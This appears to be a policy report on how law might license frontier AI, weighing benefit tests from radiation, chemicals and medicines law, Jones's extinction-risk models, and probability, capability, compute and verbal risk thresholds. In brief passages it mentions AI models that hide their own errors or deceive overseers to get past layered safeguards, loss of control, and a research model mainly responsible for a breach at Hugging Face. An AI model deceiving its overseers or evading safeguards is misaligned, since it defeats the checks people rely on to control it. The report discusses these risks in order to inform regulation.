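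The accord covers training, so it deals with the incidents that a law on uses would miss. Its outside audit also goes further than California's law. But companies choose their own auditors, and the accord sets no common testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). It creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. Several people at the White House meeting did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

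The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the looseness as an advantage. Its article *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the accord for avoiding the usual pitfalls of government licensing, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises. The commission could fairly easily prove that a company had never hired an auditor, but it would have much more trouble proving that a company's controls were not "robust". It would also have to be willing to bring the case under a president who thinks AI firms should police themselves. Cato does complain that the accord leaves companies unsure when, and on what grounds, the government may intervene.

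The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Codifying them would bind Microsoft and every other company that did not sign, but it would not create a precondition for release, because none of the four layers requires a company to withhold a model that its auditor has found unsafe.

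## How a law can weigh benefits against risks

The main proposals for approving AI systems would have officials judge only the risks. Laws on radiation, chemicals and medicines already set rules for how regulators treat benefits as well. Some of these laws prohibit even a fairly safe activity if it does too little good, while others can allow a dangerous one because people need it.

### Four tests already in law

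Radiation law allows a new practice only if its benefits justify the harm it may do. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts, recommends against adopting any new practice involving radiation unless it brings "sufficient benefit to the exposed individuals or to society" to offset the harm, according to the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Regulatory Justification decision on nuclear reactor* (2010). Under the EU's Directive 2013/59/Euratom, governments must make decisions to introduce a practice "with the intent to ensure" that the "individual or societal benefit" outweighs the damage to health. British regulations from 2004 prohibit any new type of practice until a minister finds that its "economic, social or other benefits" justify the harm it may do to people's health.

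The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, allows benefits to justify risks that are not adequately controlled. Companies need authorisation to use the most hazardous substances. Under Article 60, the European Commission must grant it if the risk is "adequately controlled". If it is not, or if scientists cannot establish a safe level of exposure, the Commission may still grant authorisation, but only if "socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk to human health or the environment" and "there are no suitable alternative substances or technologies". The EU's General Court enforced the condition about alternatives in 2019, when it struck down permission to sell certain lead-based pigments because the Commission had not properly established that there were no suitable alternatives.

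American chemicals law requires regulators to judge a chemical's risk before they consider its benefits. They previously had to consider its economic value when deciding whether the risk was "unreasonable". In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of a ban on asbestos, largely because the Environmental Protection Agency had not shown that milder rules would fail. Congress changed the law in 2016, and the agency must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". It considers benefits when it chooses how to deal with the risk, and it can exempt a critical use for a limited time if no feasible safer alternative exists. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

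Anyone drafting an AI law around "unreasonable risk" would need to specify whether a model's benefits can make its risk reasonable. New York's legislature didn't specify this when it used the phrase in a clause it later dropped.

Medicines regulators make a single judgement about benefit and risk for each stated use. The British regulator can license a medicine only if "the positive therapeutic effects of the product outweigh the risks" to patients and the public. Thalidomide, the sedative that Frances Kelsey kept off the American market, shows why the use matters. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent patients from becoming pregnant while taking it. The danger to an unborn child had not changed, but these patients stood to gain much more than people who wanted help sleeping.

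If legislators wrote each of these tests into an AI law, regulators would treat two imaginary models very differently:

| Test borrowed from | A model with a small risk and almost no benefit | A model with a serious risk that nobody can control and a large benefit that nothing else offers |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation law | Refuse, if the benefit does not outweigh even a small risk | Might pass the benefit test, but must still meet separate limits on harm |
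| REACH | Allow, because the risk is under control | May allow |
| US chemicals law since 2016 | Allow | Restrict, perhaps with a temporary exemption for a critical use |
| Medicines law | Refuse, unless it works for a stated use | Allow for that use, if the benefit outweighs the risk |

The sentence in the March 2023 open letter is closest to radiation law, because it requires a system to have both positive effects and manageable risks. A law modelled on REACH would do almost the opposite of ControlAI's bill, under which benefits are no defence.

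### Two reactors before Parliament

In 2010 the British government applied the radiation test to two new nuclear reactor designs, the EPR from the French company Areva and the AP1000 from the American company Westinghouse.

The industry wrote the first version of the case. The chairman of the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, told the House of Lords that the association had drafted the report on which the regulations were based (Hansard, 2010). The government then held three consultations over three years. One minister, the energy secretary Chris Huhne, was responsible for the decision. He took advice from the nuclear regulators, the Health Protection Agency and a scientific committee on radiation and health, which had found no evidence of unusual clusters of childhood cancer near British nuclear power stations.

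Huhne counted three main benefits: a more secure electricity supply, lower carbon emissions, and gains to the wider economy from jobs, skills and a stronger supply chain. The main harm was radiation. On average, 84% of a person's yearly dose came from natural sources and 15% from medical procedures, which left about 1% for everything else, including existing nuclear power stations. Huhne concluded that new reactors would add very little to this, and that legal dose limits would apply in any case. He also considered accidents, terrorism, the spread of nuclear weapons, and waste. No country had yet opened a deep repository for spent fuel, but he was satisfied that Britain could build one.

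Nobody converted the benefits and harms into a common unit. Huhne accepted that he was balancing things "not obviously comparable in their substance and effect", and said this had not stopped him from deciding. He didn't need a precise calculation because he thought the benefits were large and the harm very small. He could also draw on decades of experience with similar reactors. The decision would have been much harder if the benefits and harm had both been large, as they may be for frontier AI.

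He did not have to show that the reactors were better than wind farms or gas plants, because the test weighs a practice's benefits only against its own harms. He thought harm overseas, such as harm to uranium miners, fell outside the test, but he considered it anyway and judged it limited.

The *Justification Decision (Generation of Electricity by the EPR Nuclear Reactor) Regulations 2010* also cover later versions of the EPR, provided that the balance of benefits and harms "does not materially differ". They exclude the use of fuel containing recycled plutonium and the reprocessing of spent fuel. Legislators could take the same approach to AI, requiring a new decision for a major change in how people use a model but not for every small update.

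Huhne decided against holding a public inquiry, according to the UK government's *Statement by Secretary of State on provision in Regulation 17(1)*. George Regan, who chaired NFLA, a group of local authorities opposed to nuclear power, said he was "extremely disappointed" that the government was taking such an important decision without one.

Both Houses of Parliament had to approve the regulations. When the Lords debated them on 17 November, only four peers besides the minister made speeches. One of them, Lord Teverson, asked whether anyone could justify new reactors before solving the problem of long-term waste, but he did not force a vote. A week later the Commons approved the EPR regulations by 519 votes to 27, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Deferred Divisions* (2010). The opponents included Paul Flynn, a Labour MP who had tabled a motion asking the government to withdraw both sets of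 regulations (Flynn (2010), *Draft Statutory Instruments On Nuclear Justification*), and Andy Burnham, now the prime minister. MPs could accept or reject the decision but not amend it.

This procedure gave Parliament a real veto, but the minister who weighed the benefits was also trying to bring them about. The Department of Energy and Climate Change listed justification among its "facilitative actions" to help companies build nuclear power stations. An AI minister responsible for both growth and safety would be in the same position.

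The benefits were also only forecasts, and nobody was required to deliver them. In the Lords debate, peers talked of new stations opening by 2017. As of late 2026, the EPR at Hinkley Point in Somerset is still under construction, and nobody has built an AP1000 in Britain. A minister can reassess a justification decision if important new evidence appears, but a company keeps its permission even if the promised benefits are late.

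### How much risk faster growth would justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for much faster economic growth.

In Jones's simpler model, using AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones values a year of the average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 or so that person consumes annually. A 1% chance of losing that year of life is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of a year's consumption. Since the gain is 10%, society should use the AI. If the risk were 2% a year, the loss would be about 12%, and society should not use the AI at all.

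At a yearly risk of 1%, society still has to decide when to stop. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and will give up more of it to stay alive. If growth is 10% a year, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the loss from the risk then equals the gain from growth. In general, they should stop when *v* = *g*/*δ*, where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk.

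How soon *v* rises from six to ten depends on how quickly extra wealth comes to matter less to people as they get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of risk aversion, *γ*.

- **If *γ* is 1**, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however rich that person already is. With today's consumption set at 1, *v* = 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when consumption (*c*) is 55 times today's. That takes 40 years of growth, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − *e*^(−0.4), or 33%.
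- **If *γ* is 2**, every doubling adds only half as much as the one before. Now *v* = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is just 57% higher than today's. That takes four and a half years, and the total risk is about 4%.

The two societies face the same danger, enjoy the same growth and put the same value on life today, yet one should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction and the other a chance of about one in 25.

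The answers are so far apart because well-being has a ceiling when *γ* is 2. If death counts as 0 and an average American life today counts as 6, a life of infinite wealth counts as only 7. People would be risking six units to gain one, which makes sense only if they are very unlikely to die. When *γ* is 1, there is no ceiling, so a large enough gain can justify almost any risk.

In a second model, Jones assumed that society takes the whole risk at once, when it adopts the AI, and that without AI the economy would grow by 2% a year. He then calculated the highest risk worth accepting:

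| What AI brings if nothing goes wrong | *γ* close to 1 | *γ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% |
| Infinite wealth immediately | 93% | 7.1% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% |

The last row shows that the acceptable risk depends heavily on the kind of benefit. In the model, halving the death rate would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does. So even cautious people should accept far more risk from an AI that cures diseases than from one that only makes them rich.

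Jones describes his yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up", and he did not set out to recommend a limit. His model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is much worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild, and they would want lower limits than his model implies.

The most awkward result for a legislator is how much the answer depends on *γ*. Testing a model could in principle reveal more about its dangers, but not how much people should care about becoming 55 times richer. Economists can estimate *γ* from how people save and insure themselves, but those choices involve far smaller changes in wealth. Officials who used a formula like this would have to choose a value for *γ*, and that choice could determine whether a system may be built.

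### Which benefits belong to one model

SCL reports the Commons committee's figure of up to £400 billion after ten years, which seems like the kind of number needed for a benefit test. It is about an eighth of Britain's current output, or a little over 1% of extra growth a year.

Under Jones's rule, if a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, an extra 1.2% of growth a year would justify an extinction risk of at most 0.2% a year, or one in 500. The limit is the same whether *γ* is 1 or 2, because both versions start from the same value of life today.

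Even one in 500 is far too generous as a limit for a single model, because it is based on everything AI might do for Britain. Much of the gain would come from firms making better use of models that already exist. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that Britain must spread AI throughout the economy to get the full benefit, and that this won't happen unless people trust it. An official deciding on the next model would have to subtract whatever existing models would achieve anyway. If they would deliver £350 billion of the £400 billion, the new model would add at most £50 billion, and less if other new models were about to offer the same benefits.

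Some of the benefits may not need a frontier model. A specialised program that predicts the shapes of proteins can help develop drugs without being able to write software or run a business. If a legislature copied REACH's condition about alternatives, a developer that cited medical research would have to show that narrower tools could not do the same work. Without such a condition, the developer could use the most appealing benefits of AI in general to justify a particular system.

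The approach used for medicines would make the claims easier to check. A developer could name a use, such as diagnosing a disease, and run a trial comparing the new model with the old one. Regulators could then allow that use first, much as Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners. A developer could not run a trial for each of a general-purpose model's thousands of uses, but an official would still learn more from a few good trials than from a forecast for the whole economy.

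### Who gains and who bears the risk

Each person in Britain would get about £5,700 if the £400 billion were divided equally, but it won't be. A company's shareholders might gain a great deal while some of its clerks lose their jobs, and the total would be the same even if all of it went to a few thousand people.

An engineered pandemic or a loss of control over an AI system could kill people in countries that have no AI companies and receive little of the new wealth. A British minister who left out harm abroad, as Huhne thought he was entitled to do with uranium mining, would ignore most of the people in danger. Counting foreign victims but only British gains would understate the benefits.

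Jones's model avoids the problem by assuming that the same people enjoy the growth and face the risk. He points out that poorer people have more to gain from extra income and so might accept more danger, but that argument works only if the income reaches them. He also worries about who is taking the decision at present. Entrepreneurs who are unusually comfortable with risk "may be more willing to take these gambles" than the average person, he told SIEPR, in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*

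A benefit test adds up gains and losses across society, so on its own it could let officials approve a practice that seriously harms a few people because it helps many others a little. Radiation law prevents this partly by limiting the dose that any one member of the public may receive, however large the benefit to everyone else.

### Building later instead of never

The result of a benefit test also depends on what would happen if the AI system were not built. In Jones's second model, a society where *γ* is 2 should accept a risk of up to 7.1% in return for infinite wealth. If the economy would never grow again without AI, the limit would double to about 14%, because people would have less to lose.

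In practice, the alternative to building a powerful system now is usually to build it later. Jones mentions that waiting may be best if the risk can fall, but he doesn't calculate when. His equations are easy to extend to this question. If *γ* stays at 2 and an AI would bring infinite wealth with a 5% risk of extinction, building it is better than never building it, because 5% is below the limit of 7.1%. But waiting five years is better still if the risk falls to 4% in that time. People would lose only five years of the extra wealth, and both their survival and all the later wealth would be more likely.

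If the AI would also halve the death rate, waiting is much harder to justify, because people it could have saved would die in the meantime. A five-year wait would then be justified only if it cut the risk from 5% to below about 1.8%. These figures have all the weaknesses of Jones's model, but they show that a system can pass a test that compares building it now with never building it, and still fail one that compares building it now with waiting.

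They also show that an official would most need to know how fast the risk would fall during the wait. That depends partly on how much people spend on reducing it. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most of the cases he considered. For the United States that is more than $310 billion a year, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), and Jones says the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". If he is right, it will often be best to approve a risky system only after more safety work, which officials cannot do if the law lets them answer only yes or no.

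The £400 billion figure compares an economy with AI to one without it, so it doesn't measure the cost of waiting either. If the next model came out a year late, Britain would get part of that sum a year later and would keep using the older models until then.

### When a benefit test would change the decision

A benefit test is worth adding to a risk limit only if the two would sometimes lead to different decisions.

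To act as a hurdle, a benefit test would have to stop some models that were within the risk limit but did too little good. There may not be many of these, because companies spend huge sums on training in the expectation that customers will pay for the result, and customers seldom pay for something useless. The test would matter more if the limit still allowed a substantial risk, and if some new models added little to what safer ones could already do.

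Officials could try out such a test before making it law. They could ask several independent teams to estimate what models released two or three years ago would each add, using only information available before release. If the teams broadly agreed and their estimates resembled what happened, a regulator could probably use the method. If they disagreed widely, or rated every model as moderately beneficial, the test would create paperwork without changing any decisions.

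A benefit test that serves as an excuse would allow some models that exceed the risk limit. Its supporters would need a convincing example, such as a disease that researchers could probably cure with a particular model but not with a weaker or narrower one. They would also have to show that no safeguard or reasonable delay could bring the risk within the limit.

Both uses require an existing risk limit, and there are hardly any. The companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed barely define how much risk they would tolerate, and the British government has not set a limit. If a legislature introduced a benefit test before setting a risk limit, developers could claim very large benefits, and officials would have no agreed level of risk at which to refuse permission.

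## How an unacceptable level of risk can be defined

A legislature that wants to keep dangerous AI systems off the market has to decide how dangerous is too dangerous. It can write the limit into law as a probability of a stated harm, an ability that a model may not have without safeguards, an amount of computing, or a phrase such as "unreasonable risk". A law meant to prevent an engineered pandemic could use any of them:

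| Type of limit | How the law might read | What it measures | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | No model may raise the yearly chance of a pandemic by more than 1 in 200,000 | Likelihood and severity of harm | Nobody directly, so officials rely on experts' estimates |
| Capability threshold | No one may release a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, unless strong safeguards are in place | What the model can do | Testers with access to the finished model |
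| Compute threshold | Developers must notify the regulator before training a model with more than 10^26 operations | The size of the training run | The developer in advance, and an inspector with access to its records |
| Verbal standard | No one may release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of mass death | Whatever the regulator or court considers relevant | A regulator, and in the end a court |

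### Stating a probability

Aviation regulators already define unacceptable levels of risk. In the United States, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how regulators set such limits in aviation, shipping, spaceflight and nuclear power, and makes the first detailed proposal for similar limits on AI.

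A risk threshold limits how likely people are to be hurt and how badly, which is what the public cares about. Thresholds for different dangers can use the same unit, so a legislature doesn't accidentally tolerate ten times as many deaths from cyberattacks as from pathogens. Companies also know the limit before they estimate a model's risk, so they can't decide what is acceptable after seeing the estimate.

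A numerical limit on risk means little until the law specifies what it covers. American rocket launches used to have three separate limits of 30 in a million, one each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the same total. If an AI law set a separate limit for each danger, the total risk it allowed would grow with each danger added to the list.

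The law must also specify the period and area over which risk is assessed. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a year might suit companies' planning, but a terrorist group could take longer than that to make a biological weapon with a model's help. American nuclear regulators consider people within 50 miles of a plant when assessing risk to society, whereas a model could harm people anywhere. Drafters would also have to decide which consequences count. They might include attacks by a model's users but leave out harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

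The main weakness of a risk threshold is that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. The information experts need is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about terrorists. A strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different experts judge each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, which would make the overall estimate harder to manipulate.

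### How much testing a small probability would need

Suppose a legislature allows a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that AI causes a catastrophe. If 20 frontier models share this allowance equally, each may have a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000.

Statisticians can work out how many trials without a failure would show that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 200,000. If the model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p* this is very close to *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For a rate of 1 in 200,000, they need about 600,000 trials. If the model fails once, they need about 950,000 in total.

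Because the limit applies to a year, each trial must represent a whole year of the model's use by everyone who has access to it. Even if all 20 models were equally safe and testers could pool the results, the models would need 30,000 years to complete 600,000 trials. Testing single tasks instead of whole years doesn't help, because if people give a model a billion tasks a year, the risk allowed per task is a billion times smaller and testers need a billion times as many trials.

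The trials must also be independent and representative. Asking a model the same question 600,000 times provides little more evidence than asking it a few times, and changing the question slightly can change the result. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after minor changes in wording or format. A fully realistic trial of a catastrophe would risk causing one, so testers have to use simulations.

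Levy and Perl think regulators could still certify some AI systems statistically. An authority would set an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. Testers would then make many small random changes to an input, record the system's confidence in its highest-rated wrong answer each time, and fit a bell curve to the results. They could use the tail of the curve to estimate how often the system would fail, even if it never failed during the test. The estimates were within 1% of the true figures on networks of about 300 neurons, which were small enough for an exact calculation.

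This method could work well for a product with a single job, such as the automatic braking system that Levy and Perl use to demonstrate it. It is much less suitable for a general-purpose model that people might misuse, because it deliberately excludes malicious attacks. An attacker looks for the input most likely to succeed instead of choosing one at random. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that the results don't always follow a bell curve.

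Nuclear engineers need evidence for similarly small probabilities, and they get it by breaking an accident into steps. If an accident can happen only when three independent safeguards fail, and each fails one time in 100, all three will fail together one time in a million. Engineers can support a failure rate of 1 in 100 with only about 300 failure-free trials of each safeguard.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explains why this approach is hard to transfer to AI. The approach assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, but a general-purpose model operates in open-ended settings and can hide its own errors. The safeguards may not be independent either, since a model that learned to deceive its overseers might get past all three at once. The EU's Code of Practice tells companies to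 use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what those are. Two companies could therefore report very different risks for similar models, and a regulator would struggle to show that either was wrong.

That leaves expert opinion. Evan Hubinger estimates the risk at over 10% within a decade. If it is spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, or 100 times what the imaginary legislature allows for all 20 models together, so the industry would comply only if the estimate were 100 times too high.

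But an official could not use his estimate to refuse a particular model. He considers the risk from current models low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, so most of the 10% presumably comes from systems not yet built. Another expert might put the risk at 1 in 100,000 a year, and at present nobody could prove either wrong.

### Limiting what a model can do

Companies mostly use capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds, because testers can examine a model's abilities more easily than they can estimate its risk. But an ability's danger also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get past the safeguards, and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend starting with an acceptable level of risk. Experts would then model how an ability could lead to harm and work out how much of that ability would push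 the risk over the limit.

For example, suppose officials expect five groups a year to try to start a pandemic with a particular model's help, and expect its safeguards to stop 99% of these attempts. On average, one group would get help every 20 years. To keep the yearly risk within 1 in 200,000, that help must not raise a group's chance of success by more than 1 in 10,000. If 50 groups a year try, or if the safeguards stop only 90% of attempts, that limit must be ten times stricter.

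In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, without considering how likely this was. Ziosi and colleagues described much the same problem two years later. A threshold that ignores likelihood may be too strict if hardly anyone would misuse the ability, or too lax if many people would. Companies may also unknowingly tolerate much more risk from one ability than from another.

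Capability thresholds can also miss harms that don't depend on a model being especially capable. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of risks to fundamental rights. A fairly weak model could discriminate against job applicants, and a more capable model might even discriminate less. A capability threshold is also only as reliable as the tests used to measure the capabilities it covers.

Koessler and colleagues still think companies should mainly rely on capability thresholds for now, and use risk thresholds to help set them. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates became more reliable. In the meantime, a company whose model exceeded a risk threshold might have to notify its regulator or have outsiders carry out more tests, rather than automatically having to stop the model.

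### Counting computing power

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, used 10^26. The order required developers of models above its threshold to notify the government before they began training, and to report how they protected the model's weights and what adversarial testing had found. Running without interruption, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach 10^25 in about 12 days and 10^26 in about four months.

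Training compute is easy to measure but is only an indirect guide to risk. More compute has usually produced more capable models, and more capable models can usually do more harm, but neither relationship is fixed.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. If this amount halves every year, a model that takes slightly more than 10^26 operations to train today would take about half as many next year, which would put it below the threshold in the Biden order. After four years it would take about 6 × 10^24 and fall below the EU's threshold too, even though it would be just as able to help a terrorist. The European Commission could still designate it individually as posing systemic risk.

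Developers can also make a system much more capable after training by using more compute to run it. They can let the model work on a problem for longer, have it try many answers and keep the best, or run thousands of copies as a team. None of this adds to the compute used in training, so a model below the threshold could become more dangerous and still be below it.

Changing the compute threshold can't fully solve this problem. Legislators have a reason to lower it as algorithms improve, because dangerous models will need less compute, but also a reason to raise it as chips get cheaper, because more developers of ordinary models will exceed it.

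Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as an initial filter, to identify models that need closer examination and better security. The EU's Act and the Biden order mainly use it this way. The Sanders and Casar bill would give it a bigger role, because exceeding 10^25 operations would be enough to pause a project.

### Leaving the limit in words

A standard such as "unreasonable risk" lets regulators and courts consider a model's abilities, its safeguards, the cost of further precautions and perhaps its benefits, and it doesn't become outdated when algorithms improve. But developers can't be sure what it allows. One judge might accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic from a model that speeds up medical research, while another might reject 1 in a million.

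Courts and regulators can make such phrases clearer over time, as they have with the British duty to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In 1949, the Court of Appeal considered the meaning of "reasonably practicable" in a case brought against the National Coal Board after a miner's death. Courts have since developed the law through many cases about workplace accidents. But legislators would want the meaning to be clear before the first AI catastrophe.

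### How British nuclear regulation combines words and numbers

Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk was tolerable. HSE (1988) did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates safety at Britain's nuclear sites, still bases its decisions on this approach.

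ONR divides risks into three regions. It considers the highest risks unacceptable unless there are exceptional circumstances. The lowest are broadly acceptable, and inspectors normally don't press operators to reduce them further. Risks in between are tolerable, which means people are willing to live with them in return for certain benefits, provided the operator keeps them under control and reduces them where it can.

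The operator's legal duty to reduce risk applies in all three regions, but inspectors concentrate on the middle one, where most nuclear activities fall. An operator must take a precaution unless it can show that the money, time and trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It may therefore have to take a precaution whose burden somewhat outweighs its safety benefit. Inspectors usually start by comparing a site with established good practice, and don't always require a numerical calculation.

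ONR's figures for accidents involving radiation are:

| Harm from accidents at a site | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

The risk to one person and the risk of many deaths need separate limits. Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by it in any year. They might die separately, at a rate of about one a year, or all together in an accident that happens once in 10,000 years on average. Each person faces the same risk either way, but the probability of the accident is ten times ONR's limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people.

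If the catastrophe in the earlier example is human extinction, a 1 in 10,000 chance each year puts everyone at ONR's limit for an individual and means an expected loss of about 800,000 lives a year. Each model's share of that chance, 1 in 200,000, would be in ONR's tolerable region for an accident that killed 100 people. But ONR has no separate figure for accidents that kill millions, so its limits don't show how much stricter a limit on extinction should be.

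Other regulators' figures don't establish what the limit should be either. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, so a legislature could find precedents for very different limits.

Most of ONR's figures are not legally binding, although some limits on radiation doses are. An ageing plant that exceeds a non-binding limit may keep operating if its operator has no practicable way to reduce the risk quickly and has a clear plan to reduce it as soon as possible. In 2026 ONR proposed revising its principles to clarify what the figures are for. The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, keeps the figures above but states that the risk framework has "no legal status". ONR (2026) also proposes calling the figures "risk indicators" instead of "numerical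 targets". ONR expects to publish the final version in December, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

A legislature could copy this arrangement for AI by requiring developers to take every reasonably practicable precaution and having a regulator publish figures as guidance. The duty would be useful even if nobody could estimate a model's total risk. For example, properly isolating a test system from the internet is cheap compared with training a frontier model, and after the incidents of summer 2026, a developer could hardly argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

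AI companies often argue that if they slow down, a less careful rival will take the lead. ONR would not consider an argument like this when judging whether an operator had done everything reasonably practicable, because it looks only at what the operator can control. But it can consider separately whether stopping work at one site would increase the risk elsewhere. An AI regulator would need a rule on how to treat this argument, since every company could make it.

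The nuclear approach would be harder to apply to AI because developers have far fewer established good practices to follow. Critics also think the duty is vague and can make companies too cautious. The biggest problem is that a company could take every practicable precaution and still have a model that is far too dangerous. To stop that model, a regulator would need to use the upper limit, and would again face the problem of estimating the risk.

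### Why the baseline matters

Many developers assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. This makes sense for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, because a company should not have to answer for attacks that would have happened anyway. Koessler and colleagues advise measuring the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

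However, developers disagree about the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that some compare a model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, while others compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's.

If a law compares each new model's risk with a baseline of the models already available, the total risk can climb with each release. Suppose the law allows each new model to add up to 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If every model adds the maximum, the added risk will reach 1 in 10,000 after ten releases and 1 in 1,000 after 100, even though every company has obeyed the law. Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning by Alaga and Chen about this "boiling frog" dynamic. Including rivals' expected future models in the baseline could worsen the problem, because each company could then excuse its own recklessness by predicting that its rivals would be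 reckless too.

European transport regulators require a new system to introduce no more risk than the current state of the art. This rule limits total risk when a new train replaces an old one. But a new AI model often adds to the models already in use, and nobody can withdraw the open-weight ones, so total risk could grow even if every new model met the rule.

Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the level of risk in a particular year, would show the increase in risk. But if existing models had already used up the allowance, a new model would fail even if it was no more dangerous than its rivals, and refusing it might barely reduce the total risk. The legislature that shared its allowance among 20 models would have the same difficulty with a 21st. Officials would have to reduce every model's share, refuse the new model or accept a higher total.

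Defining an unacceptable level of risk would also require a way to add up different kinds of risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' frameworks usually treat each risk separately and give no clear rule for combining them. A model could stay just within its limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and still be more dangerous overall than a model that slightly exceeded one limit.

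### What would settle the choice

A law can combine several of these limits. It could require developers to report large training runs, test the resulting models for dangerous abilities, and take every reasonably practicable precaution. Lawmakers face a harder choice about whether a regulator should also be able to reject a model because its estimated probability of causing a catastrophe is too high.

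Whether to define unacceptable risk by a probability limit or by capability thresholds depends on how accurate the risk estimates are. Experts could begin to test their accuracy by forecasting harms that happen often. For example, they could predict how much money criminals will steal with AI's help next year, or how many near misses developers will report, and compare their predictions with the results. If they were regularly wrong by a factor of 100, a limit of 1 in 200,000 would be too precise to be meaningful, and capability thresholds would be a better basis for decisions. Accurate forecasts would make a probability limit more credible, although experts who can predict fraud may still be wrong about the risk of extinction.

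Regulators could check the other thresholds more directly. They could test a sample of models just below the compute threshold, and lower or replace the threshold if many of those models had dangerous abilities. Incident reports would help show whether models above a capability threshold cause more serious harm than models below it.

None of this evidence can determine how much risk people should accept. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1% over a century. Two people could agree on that calculation and on everything AI might do for them, and still disagree about whether to allow it.

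## Whether a system's danger can be known before it is built

A limit on risk can work as a condition for building an AI system only if someone can tell beforehand whether the system will exceed it. Officials could rely on forecasts from smaller models and earlier trends, tests at stages during training, or a safety case, which is a developer's written argument that its safeguards will be enough. These all provide useful evidence, but events in 2026 exposed serious weaknesses in them.

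### Forecasts from smaller models and earlier trends

Developers forecast a large model's performance by training small ones. They measure each small model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, and fit a curve such as *L* = *c* + *aC*^(−*b*), where *L* is that error, *C* is the training compute, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. They then use the curve to calculate the expected error of a much larger model. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's error from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute.

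A model with a lower error in predicting text is usually more capable, but legislators can't tell from the error curve which dangerous abilities it will have or how it will use them. Size is a poor guide to behaviour too. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the research model mainly responsible for the breach at Hugging Face was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part.

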